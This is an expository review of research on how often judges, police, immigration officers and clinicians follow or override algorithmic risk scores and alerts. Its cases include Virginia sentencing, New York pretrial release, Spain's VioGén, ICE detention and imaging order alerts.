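Virginia used a score at a later stage, after conviction. In the 1990s the state lengthened sentences for violent crimes and required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85 percent of their terms. Legislators worried that prisons would overflow, so they asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. Virginia adopted the tool statewide in 2002.

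The score applied only to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. Diversion meant probation, a community sanction or, for those facing prison, a shorter term in jail.

Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief estimates that full compliance would have raised the diversion rate by up to 25 percent. Instead it slipped from 34 to 33 percent, and the share of eligible people whom judges incarcerated went from 81 to 82 percent. (These add up to more than 100 because some people counted as diverted still went to jail.)

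Virginia's judges did respond to the score. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences than they otherwise would have, and those with lower scores received shorter ones. As in Dane County, these changes offset each other in the total.

Virginia's tool recommended diversion for low scorers and never recommended a longer sentence. But a judge may treat a high score, or the lack of a diversion recommendation, as a reason to be harsher. A score that legislators intend only to divert people from prison can therefore keep others there longer. Albright's figures show no such reaction in Kentucky, where the law also did not address high scores, possibly because most judges there knew the risk levels before the law changed.

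In the 2024 version, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. They also report that judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that the judges had aims besides the one the tool served. In the 2019 version, they also report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

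### Why the effects faded

| Place | What changed | Early effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Compulsory score and a presumption against money bail | Release without money bail up 13 points | More than half of the gain gone after about four and a half years |
| Texas county | A risk score, overnight | Nonfinancial bonds up 6.5 percent | No effect after two months |
| Virginia | A score advising diversion for some | Sentences moved towards the scores, with no fall in incarceration | Judges appeared to use the scores less |

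Kentucky had the largest effect, and part of it lasted for years. Albright's average of 15 points covers the first two years, so the gain cannot have shrunk as quickly as it did in Texas. The statute and its duty to give reasons may explain Kentucky's result, but comparing two states that differ in many other ways cannot establish this.

One common explanation for why the scores' effect fades is that judges pay attention to a new tool and then stop looking at it. This fits the two-month effect in Texas well but Kentucky's slow decline poorly.

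Dane County offers a better test, because the trial there ran for 30 months. Among people who scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, signature bonds were 13 percentage points less common with the printout over that period. If the printout had mattered only in the first two months, and cases had arrived at a steady rate, the average difference could not have exceeded 7 points, even if the printout had changed every decision in those months. So attention to a score does not always wear off within two months. But the advice here made the commissioner harsher, and advice to be lenient may be easier to abandon.

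A second possible explanation is that judges comply while court administrators and reporters are watching a reform, then return to their habits when the attention moves elsewhere. The Dane County trial cannot rule this out, because researchers were watching throughout, and that could be why the effect continued. None of the studies of Kentucky, Texas or Virginia measured how closely anyone was checking on judges, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A state could test it cheaply by sending some judges, chosen at random, a regular report on how often they override the presumption.

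Publicized crimes are the third candidate, and there is at least some evidence about judges' behavior. Albright cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), which found that judges became harsher after the police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Most state judges must seek reelection or reappointment, and Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to give harsher sentences as an election approaches.

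This shows that frightening news can make judges stricter, but it does not explain why an effect would fade. Violent arrests and elections happened before these reforms too, and should have made judges harsher in both periods. Bad news could explain the decline only if it made judges less willing specifically to follow the recommendation, for instance because they stopped believing that the rule protected them from blame. In Texas, Sloan and colleagues found no increase in violent pretrial crime that might have alarmed judges, although a single notorious case would not show up in a crime rate.

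Some of Kentucky's decline may have had little to do with judges losing interest. The state kept the same scoring method only until June 2013, so "low or moderate risk" may have described a different group in 2016. Kentucky also releases some low-risk defendants automatically, which can leave judges with harder cases. If judges became stricter with high-risk defendants as well, the cause was probably a general change in attitudes or in the mix of cases, but if they became stricter only with people whom the law told them to release, the recommendation was losing its influence. Albright's data end in June 2013, before most of the decline could have occurred.

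## How often officials follow scores in daily practice

Courts often record what the tool recommended and what the judge decided, and researchers count how often the two match. Few courts withhold a score at random, as Dane County did, or introduce one overnight, as the Texas county did. The match counts cover far more decisions than any trial, but they are much harder to interpret.

### New York City

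*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares recommendations with decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. Before this first hearing, staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview people in the holding cells and check their criminal records. They give each person a score from 0 to 25, with higher scores meaning the person is more likely to attend court. The judge and both lawyers then receive one of three recommendations: release on recognizance (ROR), "consider all options," or no ROR. ROR involves no payment or supervision. The stricter choices are supervised release, bail and remand (jail without bail).

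The tool recommended ROR in 88 percent of cases and advised against it in 9 percent.

| Charge | Tool recommended ROR | Judges ordered ROR, all cases | Judges followed advice for ROR | Judges followed advice against ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% | 75% |

When the tool recommended release on recognizance (ROR) for someone facing a violent felony charge, judges set bail or remand in 41 percent of cases and ordered supervised release in 29 percent. Over the three years, judges set bail or remand against the recommendation in about 14,000 of these cases. Even among people with violent felony charges who had a perfect score of 25, only 39 percent received ROR, although an earlier validation study found that 96 percent of released people with that score attended every court date.

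The tool recommended ROR about equally often for violent and nonviolent felonies, but judges ordered it much less often for the violent ones. Among violent charges, judges followed advice for ROR in 48 percent of assault cases and 11 percent of firearm and weapons cases. The high figure for misdemeanors partly reflects the law. New York made release mandatory for nearly all misdemeanors in 2020, according to the magazine Inquest, so judges could not set bail in those cases whatever the score.

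Goh and colleagues warn that they cannot tell whether judges looked at the recommendations. Judges see the same warrants and convictions that the agency scores, so they could often reach the recommended decision without reading the recommendation. A judge who decides against the recommendation may have rejected it or never seen it.

The differences between boroughs show that a high agreement rate does not necessarily mean judges trust the tool. When the tool recommended ROR for nonviolent felonies, judges followed the advice in 72 percent of cases in the Bronx, 58 percent in Brooklyn, and between 39 and 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. When it advised against ROR for the same kind of charge, Bronx judges followed it in only 67 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 percent in the other boroughs. Bronx judges ordered ROR more often whatever the tool recommended, and more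 lenient judges will agree with more recommendations for ROR whether or not they trust the score.

Some of the raw differences arise because the boroughs handle different cases. For example, people arraigned in Manhattan were more likely to have prior convictions and warrants. After adjusting for charge, criminal history and other characteristics, Goh and colleagues found that, across all charges, judges were more likely to follow advice for ROR in the Bronx (by 11 percentage points) and Brooklyn (by 9 points) than in Staten Island.

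Judges' agreement with the tool also changed while the tool stayed the same. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of violent felony cases in which judges followed advice for release on recognizance (ROR) fell from 38 to 27 percent in Queens and rose from 26 to 35 percent in Staten Island. Something other than the scoring method must have caused these changes, such as a change in the judges, the cases or attitudes in the courthouse.

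In violent felony cases where the tool recommended ROR, judges ordered it for 26 percent of Black people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and 43 percent of white people. They set bail or ordered remand for 44, 39 and 29 percent, respectively. The tool had recommended ROR for nearly the same share of each group, so unequal recommendations cannot explain the racial gap.

After Goh and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, the gap between Black and white people fell from 17 to 9 percentage points for ROR and from 15 to 6 points for bail or remand. They attribute much of the original gap to judges giving extra weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score already counts. The remaining gap could reflect different treatment of similar defendants, but the data did not include the specific charge or the strength of the evidence, so some cases may have been less similar than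 they looked.

### Watching the hearings in New Jersey

Goh and colleagues suggest that court observers could find out how often judges refer to the assessment. *Detention or Dissent* (Torres, Vaughn and Williams, 2025) uses this kind of observation in New Jersey, where courts use the PSA. It covers 330 cases from virtual detention hearings in a single courtroom, and examines the reasons judges gave for departing from the PSA's recommendations and which facts predicted a departure.

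Judges often departed from the PSA. They either detained most defendants or released them under the most restrictive monitoring, even when the PSA indicated lower risk. Departures were linked to signs that a defendant might be dangerous, including whether he was already under monitoring and how many offenses the prosecution alleged. A judge can easily cite such facts in open court, but a stated reason may not be the one that decided the case, and a link between a fact and a departure does not show that the judge relied on that fact.

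Ahmadirouzbahani (2025), in *Judicial Reasonings & Decision-Making*, observed detention hearings in two New Jersey counties in the summer of 2020 and found that judges explained their departures from the scores differently in each county. The judges drew on their own understanding of the case as well as the lawyers' arguments.

Detention hearings are a poor basis for estimating how often judges follow the PSA in general. According to the New Jersey judiciary, a judge can detain someone until trial only if the prosecutor asks for it, so the hearings leave out everyone whose release the prosecutor accepted. Rengifo and colleagues (2021), in *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, studied a random sample of 372 supervised-release hearings in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked to depart from the recommended level of monitoring in only 16 percent of them. Judges granted most of these requests,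 and the usual result was more supervision.

New York's agreement rate, by contrast, could be higher if it covered all arrests. The figures leave out cases that ended at arraignment and people whom the police released with a ticket to appear later. Many of those people would probably have been released on their own recognizance (ROR).

Even an observer at the hearing cannot always tell what the judge considered. Rengifo and colleagues recorded whether judges followed the expected steps, such as telling defendants their scores and monitoring conditions. In 39 percent of hearings, they found at least one sign that the judge had shortened the review.

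How often officials appear to follow scores also depends on whether a study counts agreement with the score or with the recommendation. In the New Jersey Supreme Court case *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), defendant Hassan Travis had the lowest possible PSA scores for both missing court and new criminal activity, but the recommendation was against release because he was charged with robbery. A judge who detained him would have followed the recommendation but could appear in a study as having detained a low-risk defendant.

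### Agencies that rarely depart from the score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to decide how much protection a woman needs after she reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme." According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers occasionally make discreet checks on women at the lowest levels, while those at the highest level receive an alarm button.

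Officers kept the risk level the system assigned in 95 percent of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, concludes that the police treat the score as more than a recommendation. At one point the audit gives the figure as 95 percent of officers, which is a different claim because a few officers could account for most of the changes.

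The 95 percent figure may also be a poor guide to what officers do now, because it comes from a study published in 2014. The police adopted a new version of the form in 2019, and in January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Eticas audited the system without access to its data. Two years later, The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

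Officers can raise the level the software assigns but cannot lower it, so the record counts them as agreeing even when they think the software has overstated the danger.

The 5 percent is still an upper limit on how often officers decided that a woman needed more protection than the software advised. Officers have a strong reason to raise the level, since the murder of a woman whom the police rated as low risk is a terrible and very public mistake. They also had plenty of room to raise it, as 87 percent of active cases in 2021 were at one of the two lowest levels. But a higher level creates more work for the police, whereas a judge who sets bail is not responsible for running the jail. The designers set the thresholds partly to match the resources available. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when they have more work.

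US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain or release immigrants facing deportation. Obama administration officials hoped it would encourage officers to use detention less. An officer could object to the tool's advice but had to enter an explanation, and a supervisor could make a different decision.

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analyzed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Under an early version, officers objected in 33 percent of cases rated a low security risk and 18 percent of those rated a high risk. Under the version used in 2016, these figures were 20 percent and 2 percent.

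An agency can raise officers' rate of agreement with a risk tool by changing the tool's advice to suit them. Koulish and Calvo report that the administration repeatedly added, removed and reweighted risk factors to reduce objections. The published version of *The Human Factor* adds that when officers objected much more to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, later versions of the tool had more punitive scoring rules. Some officers had probably also learned to trust the tool, since objections fell even during periods when the algorithm did not change.

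The share of cases in which officers objected also rose without any change to the tool, from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 presidential election approached. The increase came from low-risk cases.

### Do officials follow strict advice more readily?

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found an even sharper contrast at ICE. Officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Overrides are a different measure from the objections to risk ratings in Koulish and Calvo's study, but both were more common when the advice was lenient. New York's judges showed a similar pattern in felony cases, which suggests that officials may accept strict advice more readily than lenient advice.

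The table compares these records to Dane County's decisions in cases with the printout and to Virginia's sentencing decisions, for which Hausman gives the override rates. The lenient outcome is ROR in New York, a signature bond in Dane County, diversion from prison or jail in Virginia, and release with or without bond at ICE.

| Setting | Lenient outcome, all cases | Overrides of lenient advice | Overrides of strict advice |
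|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, before June 2017 | About 10% | Well over half | Almost none |
| New York, violent felonies | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| Virginia sentencing | About a third | 57% | 27% |
| New York, nonviolent felonies | 42% | 49% | 11% |
| Dane County bail | 74% | 11% | 48% |
| New York, misdemeanors | 78% | 17% | 25% |

Officials overrode lenient advice more often than strict advice in the first four rows, and strict advice more often in the last two. In both groups, decisions matched the advice more often when it recommended the outcome that most people received.

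A judge who never looked at the score and ordered ROR for a random 25 of every 100 people would override 75 percent of lenient recommendations and 25 percent of strict ones, and so would appear to strongly prefer strict advice. For violent felonies in New York, judges actually overrode 70 percent of lenient recommendations and 4 percent of strict ones. They matched the recommendations more often than chance would predict, as we would expect when they and the tool consider many of the same facts, but much of the apparent preference for strict advice would exist even if no judge had read the recommendations.

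A study can show a real difference only by comparing cases in which the advice contradicts what the official would otherwise have done. The Dane County trial allows a rough version of this comparison, and it showed no sign that strict advice was more persuasive than lenient advice.

The study would also need cases that are equally close to the cutoff. New York's tool recommends ROR for so many people that they include both obvious cases and more doubtful ones. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed that recommendation for 71 percent of people with 25 points but only 37 percent of those with 19 or 20. A tool with a stricter cutoff would not recommend ROR in many of the doubtful cases, so judges would probably follow its ROR recommendations more often even if none of them made a different decision.

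The officials must also be free to choose either option. The American Immigration Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015) reports that ICE detained 80 percent of the people it arrested in the 2013 fiscal year despite the tool, and attributes this to laws that require detention in many cases. In those cases, an officer could not have followed advice to release. New York's bail law, by contrast, limits when judges can detain people.

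Officials' authority and the effort each option takes can differ as well. ICE officers answer to supervisors, and Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may explain why they almost never overrode advice to detain. If release needs a supervisor's approval and detention does not, an officer may choose detention because it is easier. A court could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which recommendation to print for cases right at the cutoff. Judges would then receive strict and lenient advice about similar people, under the same rules.

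### What happened when ICE removed the advice to release

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release from its risk assessment tool, which could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The Department of Homeland Security said the change brought ICE's processes into line with an executive order on border security, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to releasing immigrants after their arrest, so the change was due to policy rather than new evidence about risk.

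When ICE removed the tool's advice to release, releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent, even though officers had rejected most of that advice. Hausman estimated this drop with the method that Sloan and colleagues used in Texas. An evaluator who had only the override figures from before the change could have concluded that the advice hardly mattered. After the change, officers became only slightly more likely to override advice to detain, although the tool gave that advice in more than 9 of 10 cases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's advice.

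ICE also changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds on the same day. Officers may also have understood the new software as an instruction from their superiors. The loss of the advice alone may therefore have had a smaller effect.

The overall agreement rate may well have risen at the same time, because ICE had removed the recommendation its officers overrode most often and they kept following the one that remained.

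## Why judges override scores, and whether they are right to

A judge may override a score because she knows something it leaves out, weighs the charge differently, fears blame if the person commits a crime after release, or distrusts the tool. An override based on information the score leaves out can improve the decision, but one based on fear of blame mainly protects the judge. Court records rarely show why a judge overrode a score, and much of the evidence therefore comes from interviews.

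DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges in three cities that were among the first to adopt the PSA. The "override" in the title refers to a score overriding a judge's intuition, not the reverse. The model comes from earlier work by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who argue that judges, like everyone else, tend to decide quickly by intuition and should use slower reasoning to check it. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a score can prompt this check. For example, a judge about to set bail might see a low score and reconsider.

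The researchers did not test the model, and their interviews give it only mixed support. Every judge found some value in the PSA, but those who liked it most tended to see it as confirming decisions they had already reached, and thought it more useful for less experienced colleagues. The three courts had no consistent records of how often judges followed the recommendations, so the researchers could not check the judges' accounts against their decisions.

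### Information that the score leaves out

Several judges gave domestic violence as an example. They wanted to read the police report and the victim's statement, and they considered overriding the recommendation if the victim was afraid. The PSA's nine facts don't cover any of this. Another judge said he would override the recommendation for someone with known mental health problems, because judges had to "connect those dots that a pretrial services report does not understand."

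Extra information improves a decision only if it predicts something that the score misses. Policy Research Associates, which studies pretrial practice, reports that risk tools predicted misconduct equally well regardless of a person's mental health or substance use. It advises courts not to override scores on those grounds. A diagnosis alone therefore does not show that a low score is wrong. A victim's account of recent threats may be more informative, but the interviews cannot show whether judges who relied on such accounts made better predictions.

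### The seriousness of the charge

One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that it was "hard to wrap your head around" releasing someone charged with a serious burglary, even when data from a million cases suggested little risk. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan heard similar views from judges in four large American criminal courts. Many used their own moral views of particular charges to decide when a score was legitimate, according to a passage quoted in Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024). Some thought the tools gave too little weight to certain gun charges and too much to an old criminal record.

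Judges' decisions show the same pattern. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report for the research organization RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that judges who departed from recommendations often penalized criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did. Some of this is double counting of factors already in the score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where the tool already counted probation and parole. Among people with the same score, judges were still 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole.

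A judge can also accept the prediction but reject the recommendation. One judge in DeMichele and colleagues' study said that people charged with public nuisance often cycled through the court, missed hearings and received very high scores. She did not dispute that they were likely to miss court again, but she thought jailing them was counterproductive and was inclined to release them.

At sentencing, judges may consider what the crime deserves as well as the risk of reoffending, and their choices are limited by the alternatives to prison available. In the survey of Virginia judges in *Judging Risk*, strong majorities said that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account and that they lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. In 2016, Virginia's judges gave an alternative sentence to 42 percent of the eligible people the tool rated low risk. A judge with no treatment program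 nearby might send someone to prison despite agreeing with both the score and the policy behind it.

### Fear of blame

Few judges are likely to admit to an interviewer that they jailed someone to protect themselves, so their behavior is better evidence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a reelection vote, judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

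In this case, public scrutiny made judges follow the tool more. A judge who releases someone against advice to detain is especially open to blame if that person commits a crime. Advice to release makes the judge less open to blame, which is how Albright explains the effect of Kentucky's presumption. Fear of blame can therefore raise or lower the agreement rate, depending on what the tool advises.

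Angelova and colleagues (2023) also studied how a judge behaved after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide. The judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, and was back to normal by the end of that period. The extra detentions mostly affected people whom the tool recommended releasing. Misconduct among those still released fell by only 0.1 percentage points, although that estimate is imprecise.

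Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, since the judge was usually not the one who had released the violent defendant. But a judge who has just seen a release go badly may also be worried about bad press from the next one, and the data fit both explanations.

Judges can also use a score to deflect criticism of harsh decisions. The judges Esthappan interviewed for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* faced heavy caseloads, a duty to impose the least restrictive conditions and public scrutiny, and they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites high scores but not low ones will appear to accept strict advice more readily than lenient advice, even if the scores didn't affect the decisions.

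### Distrust, and whether a clearer score would help

One Virginia judge told Garrett and Monahan that he or she paid very little attention to the risk worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." A sizable minority of the judges they surveyed were very uncomfortable with using risk scores at sentencing. Others were not fully aware that the scores were available, and the state had given judges almost no training on them.

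For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk tool for sentencing. Pruss describes such tools as another layer in an already slow bureaucracy.

Judges asked DeMichele and colleagues whether factors that predicted risk elsewhere would do so in their own courts. This is a reasonable question. Policy Research Associates reports that one common tool did not accurately predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota, a group and setting that earlier validation studies had left out.

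Another judge thought it would help to see how often people with a given score returned to court. *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea by giving invented cases to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. The cases presented the risk result in terms of either success or failure, and as either a probability (such as 20 percent) or a frequency (such as 20 out of 100). Neither change affected release recommendations overall. A higher risk level led to more recommendations for conditions only when the defendant was white.

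Research in other fields had suggested that presentation can change decisions, so the result was not obvious in advance. The participants knew that nobody would go to jail because of their answers, so a real judge might respond differently. Still, a court that wants judges to follow its scores more often should not expect much from rewording them.

### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

Nobody knows what a detained person would have done after release, so it is hard to tell whether a particular override was a mistake. But if a court assigns cases by a rota, each judge receives a similar mix of defendants, and differences in their results come mainly from the judges. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants and release 800. If 120 of the first judge's releases get into trouble and 160 of the second's do, the first judge chose better, unless luck or release conditions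 explain the difference.

Anwar and colleagues compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. The second group released more than three times as many defendants as the first, but recidivism was no different between the defendants assigned to the two groups. The researchers could not explain about half of the variation in how often judges followed the advice by anything they observed about the judges. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the advice more often.

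The groups differ in releases partly by definition, because following advice to release means releasing someone. The recidivism result is more informative. If the groups received similar defendants, the stricter judges jailed far more people without any detectable benefit to public safety. The people they detained might not have committed crimes if released, or detention may have prevented some crimes before trial and led to others later, as Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found in their earlier study of bail.

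This is good evidence that the stricter judges could have released more people safely. It is weaker evidence that the recommendations improved anyone's decisions, because the judges who followed them most often, like those in the Bronx, may have been lenient anyway.

### Judges against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges chose whom to release better than the tool would have. Their 2023 study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant saw at a given time was close to random. The tool recommended detention only for people with the highest score for new criminal activity. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain. They still responded to the advice, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage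 points at the score where the recommendation changed.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests before the case ended, there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores instead. A judge who released more people than the tool recommended, but ranked them in the same order, would do exactly as well as the tool. The comparison therefore measures how well a judge predicts misconduct, regardless of how lenient the judge is.

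To make the comparison, they had to estimate how the people in jail would have behaved. They did this in three steps:

1. They took everyone at or below a given risk score and calculated, for each judge, the share released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. They drew the line that best fit these 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so for those groups the line did not have to go far beyond the data.
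3. They repeated this for other scores and used the results to estimate how the tool would have done at each judge's release rate.

| People released | Share of all defendants | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Those whom judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
| Those whom the tool recommended releasing (estimate) | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Everyone (estimate) | 100% | 14.7% |

On average, the judges' decisions led to a defendant misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's would have at the same release rate, or about 300 more offenses a year. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version for the peer-reviewed *Review of Economic Studies*.

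They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This claim is much less certain. The first and last rows of the table imply that only about 9 percent of the people judges detained would have committed misconduct, compared with 16 percent of those they released. It would be strange if judges had mostly detained the safer group. The 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the figure for detained people would be about 20 percent at the top of that range. The tool's 13.8 percent is more certain because even the top of its range, about 15.4 percent, is below the judges' rate.

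The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, so a willingness to accept more missed dates in order to prevent violence does not seem to explain them. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

In Dane County, by contrast, the score alone did worse than the commissioner, mainly because the local rule was stricter than he was. Comparing the two at the same release rate removes that difference in strictness. The mid-Atlantic judges also had less chance than the commissioner to learn anything that would justify an override. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing began, and a prosecutor almost never attended.

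The better and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates, for people with similar scores and records, so the difference in their results probably came from how they used information outside the score. The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it. After hearing about an unrelated violent arrest, the weaker judges also cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges showed no clear change.

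In a survey of 28 of these judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require money. This seems to conflict with Policy Research Associates' advice, but the better judges may have used the information to choose conditions of release rather than to justify jail. For defendants with the same risk score, they were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it.

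### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The mid-Atlantic results come from a tool that was working as designed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need further investigation. A technical fault caused the software to show them some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong.

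The workers overrode scores more often where the score was wrong. If they had overridden scores at random, or because they disliked the tool, they should have followed correct and incorrect scores about equally often in similar cases. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that the fault affected information about earlier contact with child welfare services, but that workers could see the correct information in the county's data systems. They could therefore notice that a score did not fit the family's history without knowing that the software was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault itself if the tool had shown them more information.

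The study does not establish that the workers made the right decision about each child. Even a correct score can be a poor guide to what is happening in a particular home, and the workers reduced the effects of the fault without eliminating them. But a county that required them to follow every score would have lost this partial protection against the fault. Angelova and colleagues' average cannot be used to estimate the value of such protection, because it measures the harm from overrides while the tool was working normally.

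### When a low rate of following is a problem

Overriding advice to release is a failure when judges jail many more people without any benefit, as the RAND comparison suggests. It can also mean that a person's freedom depends too much on which judge is on duty. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that bail judges in Harris County, Texas, had overridden pretrial staff's recommendations for release up to 66 percent of the time. An appeals court agreed that the county's cash bail system violated due process because judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

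Overrides are a safeguard when judges use them mainly where the score is wrong, as in Allegheny County, or where detention would be a poor response to an accurate prediction, as with the people charged with public nuisance. Whether every judge should be free to override therefore depends on how often such cases arise. Suppose overrides raise misconduct by 2.4 percentage points when the score is sound, as in the mid-Atlantic city, and lower it by 20 points when the score is faulty. The score would have to be faulty in more than about 11 percent of cases for overrides to reduce misconduct overall. A court with a well-maintained tool might do better to check it regularly for faults and limit overrides to reasons that have proved useful.

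To find those reasons, a court could require judges to record the fact that led to each override. Counting overrides would not reveal the reasons, since the better and weaker judges overrode the tool equally often. Other judges will have released people with the same fact in their files, so the court can check whether those people got into more trouble than their scores predicted. In the mid-Atlantic city, this check would have given judges little reason to detain someone for having an out-of-state address.

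## Alerts that advise against a medical order or a website

A bail judge usually sees a risk score before deciding, but a drug alert or browser warning appears after someone has made a choice, such as entering an order or clicking a link. This makes the agreement rate more informative than it is in court. If a doctor cancels an order after an alert, the alert probably caused the change, because the order would normally have gone through without it. The rate still doesn't measure the effect exactly, because some doctors would have noticed the problem themselves, and others learn from earlier alerts and stop placing orders that would trigger one.

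### An alternative one click away

By some estimates, up to 30 percent of diagnostic imaging in the United States is unnecessary. *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) tested whether alerts would reduce orders for inappropriate CTs, MRIs and other scans at Aurora Health Care, the largest health system in Wisconsin.

A clinician there orders a scan by choosing its type and a medical reason from a fixed list, for example a CT of the head for a headache. The software uses these and the patient's age and sex to look up a score from 1 to 9, based on ratings by a committee of the American College of Radiology. In the trial, if an order scored below 7 and an alternative scored higher, a pop-up showed the order's score and up to seven alternatives. The default was to keep the original order, but the clinician could choose an alternative or cancel.

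The researchers randomly chose half of 3,511 clinicians to receive the alerts for a year from December 2016. The software also scored the other half's orders but didn't show those clinicians the results, so the researchers could count the scans that qualified for an alert in both groups. Clinicians without alerts ordered an average of 17 such scans in the year. The alerts reduced this number by 1.1, or about 6 percent, with an interval from 1 to 12 percent. The comparable estimate for advice against cash bail in Dane County was a 23 percent reduction, but it was much less precise.

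Stronger advice did not have a visibly larger effect. The number of scans fell by about 7 percent both for the worst scores (1 to 3) and for middling scores (4 to 6). One possible reason is that the score uses only four facts, while the clinician has usually examined the patient. The trial did not test whether the scans that went ahead were unnecessary.

The alerts had no detectable effect on the total number of expensive scans, which was about 108 per clinician. The alerts often suggested replacing one expensive scan with another. For the average clinician, 69 percent of alerts listed at least one expensive alternative.

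Several earlier before-and-after studies of similar software found that inappropriate scans fell by 50 to 80 percent, but the hospitals may have been trying to reduce scanning in other ways at the same time. Doyle and colleagues' randomized trial avoids that problem, but clinicians could have avoided alerts by changing the stated reason for a scan. Changing "headache" to "thunderclap headache," for instance, raises the score of a head CT from 3 to 9. The researchers found no sign of this, although they describe their test as limited.

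Use of an option can even rise when clinicians more often follow a rule meant to limit it. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* describes a randomized trial at an urgent care center. Some clinicians received software based on the Ottawa Ankle Rules, a checklist for deciding which injured ankles need an X-ray. They followed the rules more often than their colleagues did but also used more ankle X-rays, so agreement rose without a fall in use, as in Dane County.

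Almost all the alerts in the Aurora trial offered an alternative, so the trial cannot show whether offering one made a difference. A trial of antibiotic prescribing tested this directly.

### A reason that others will read

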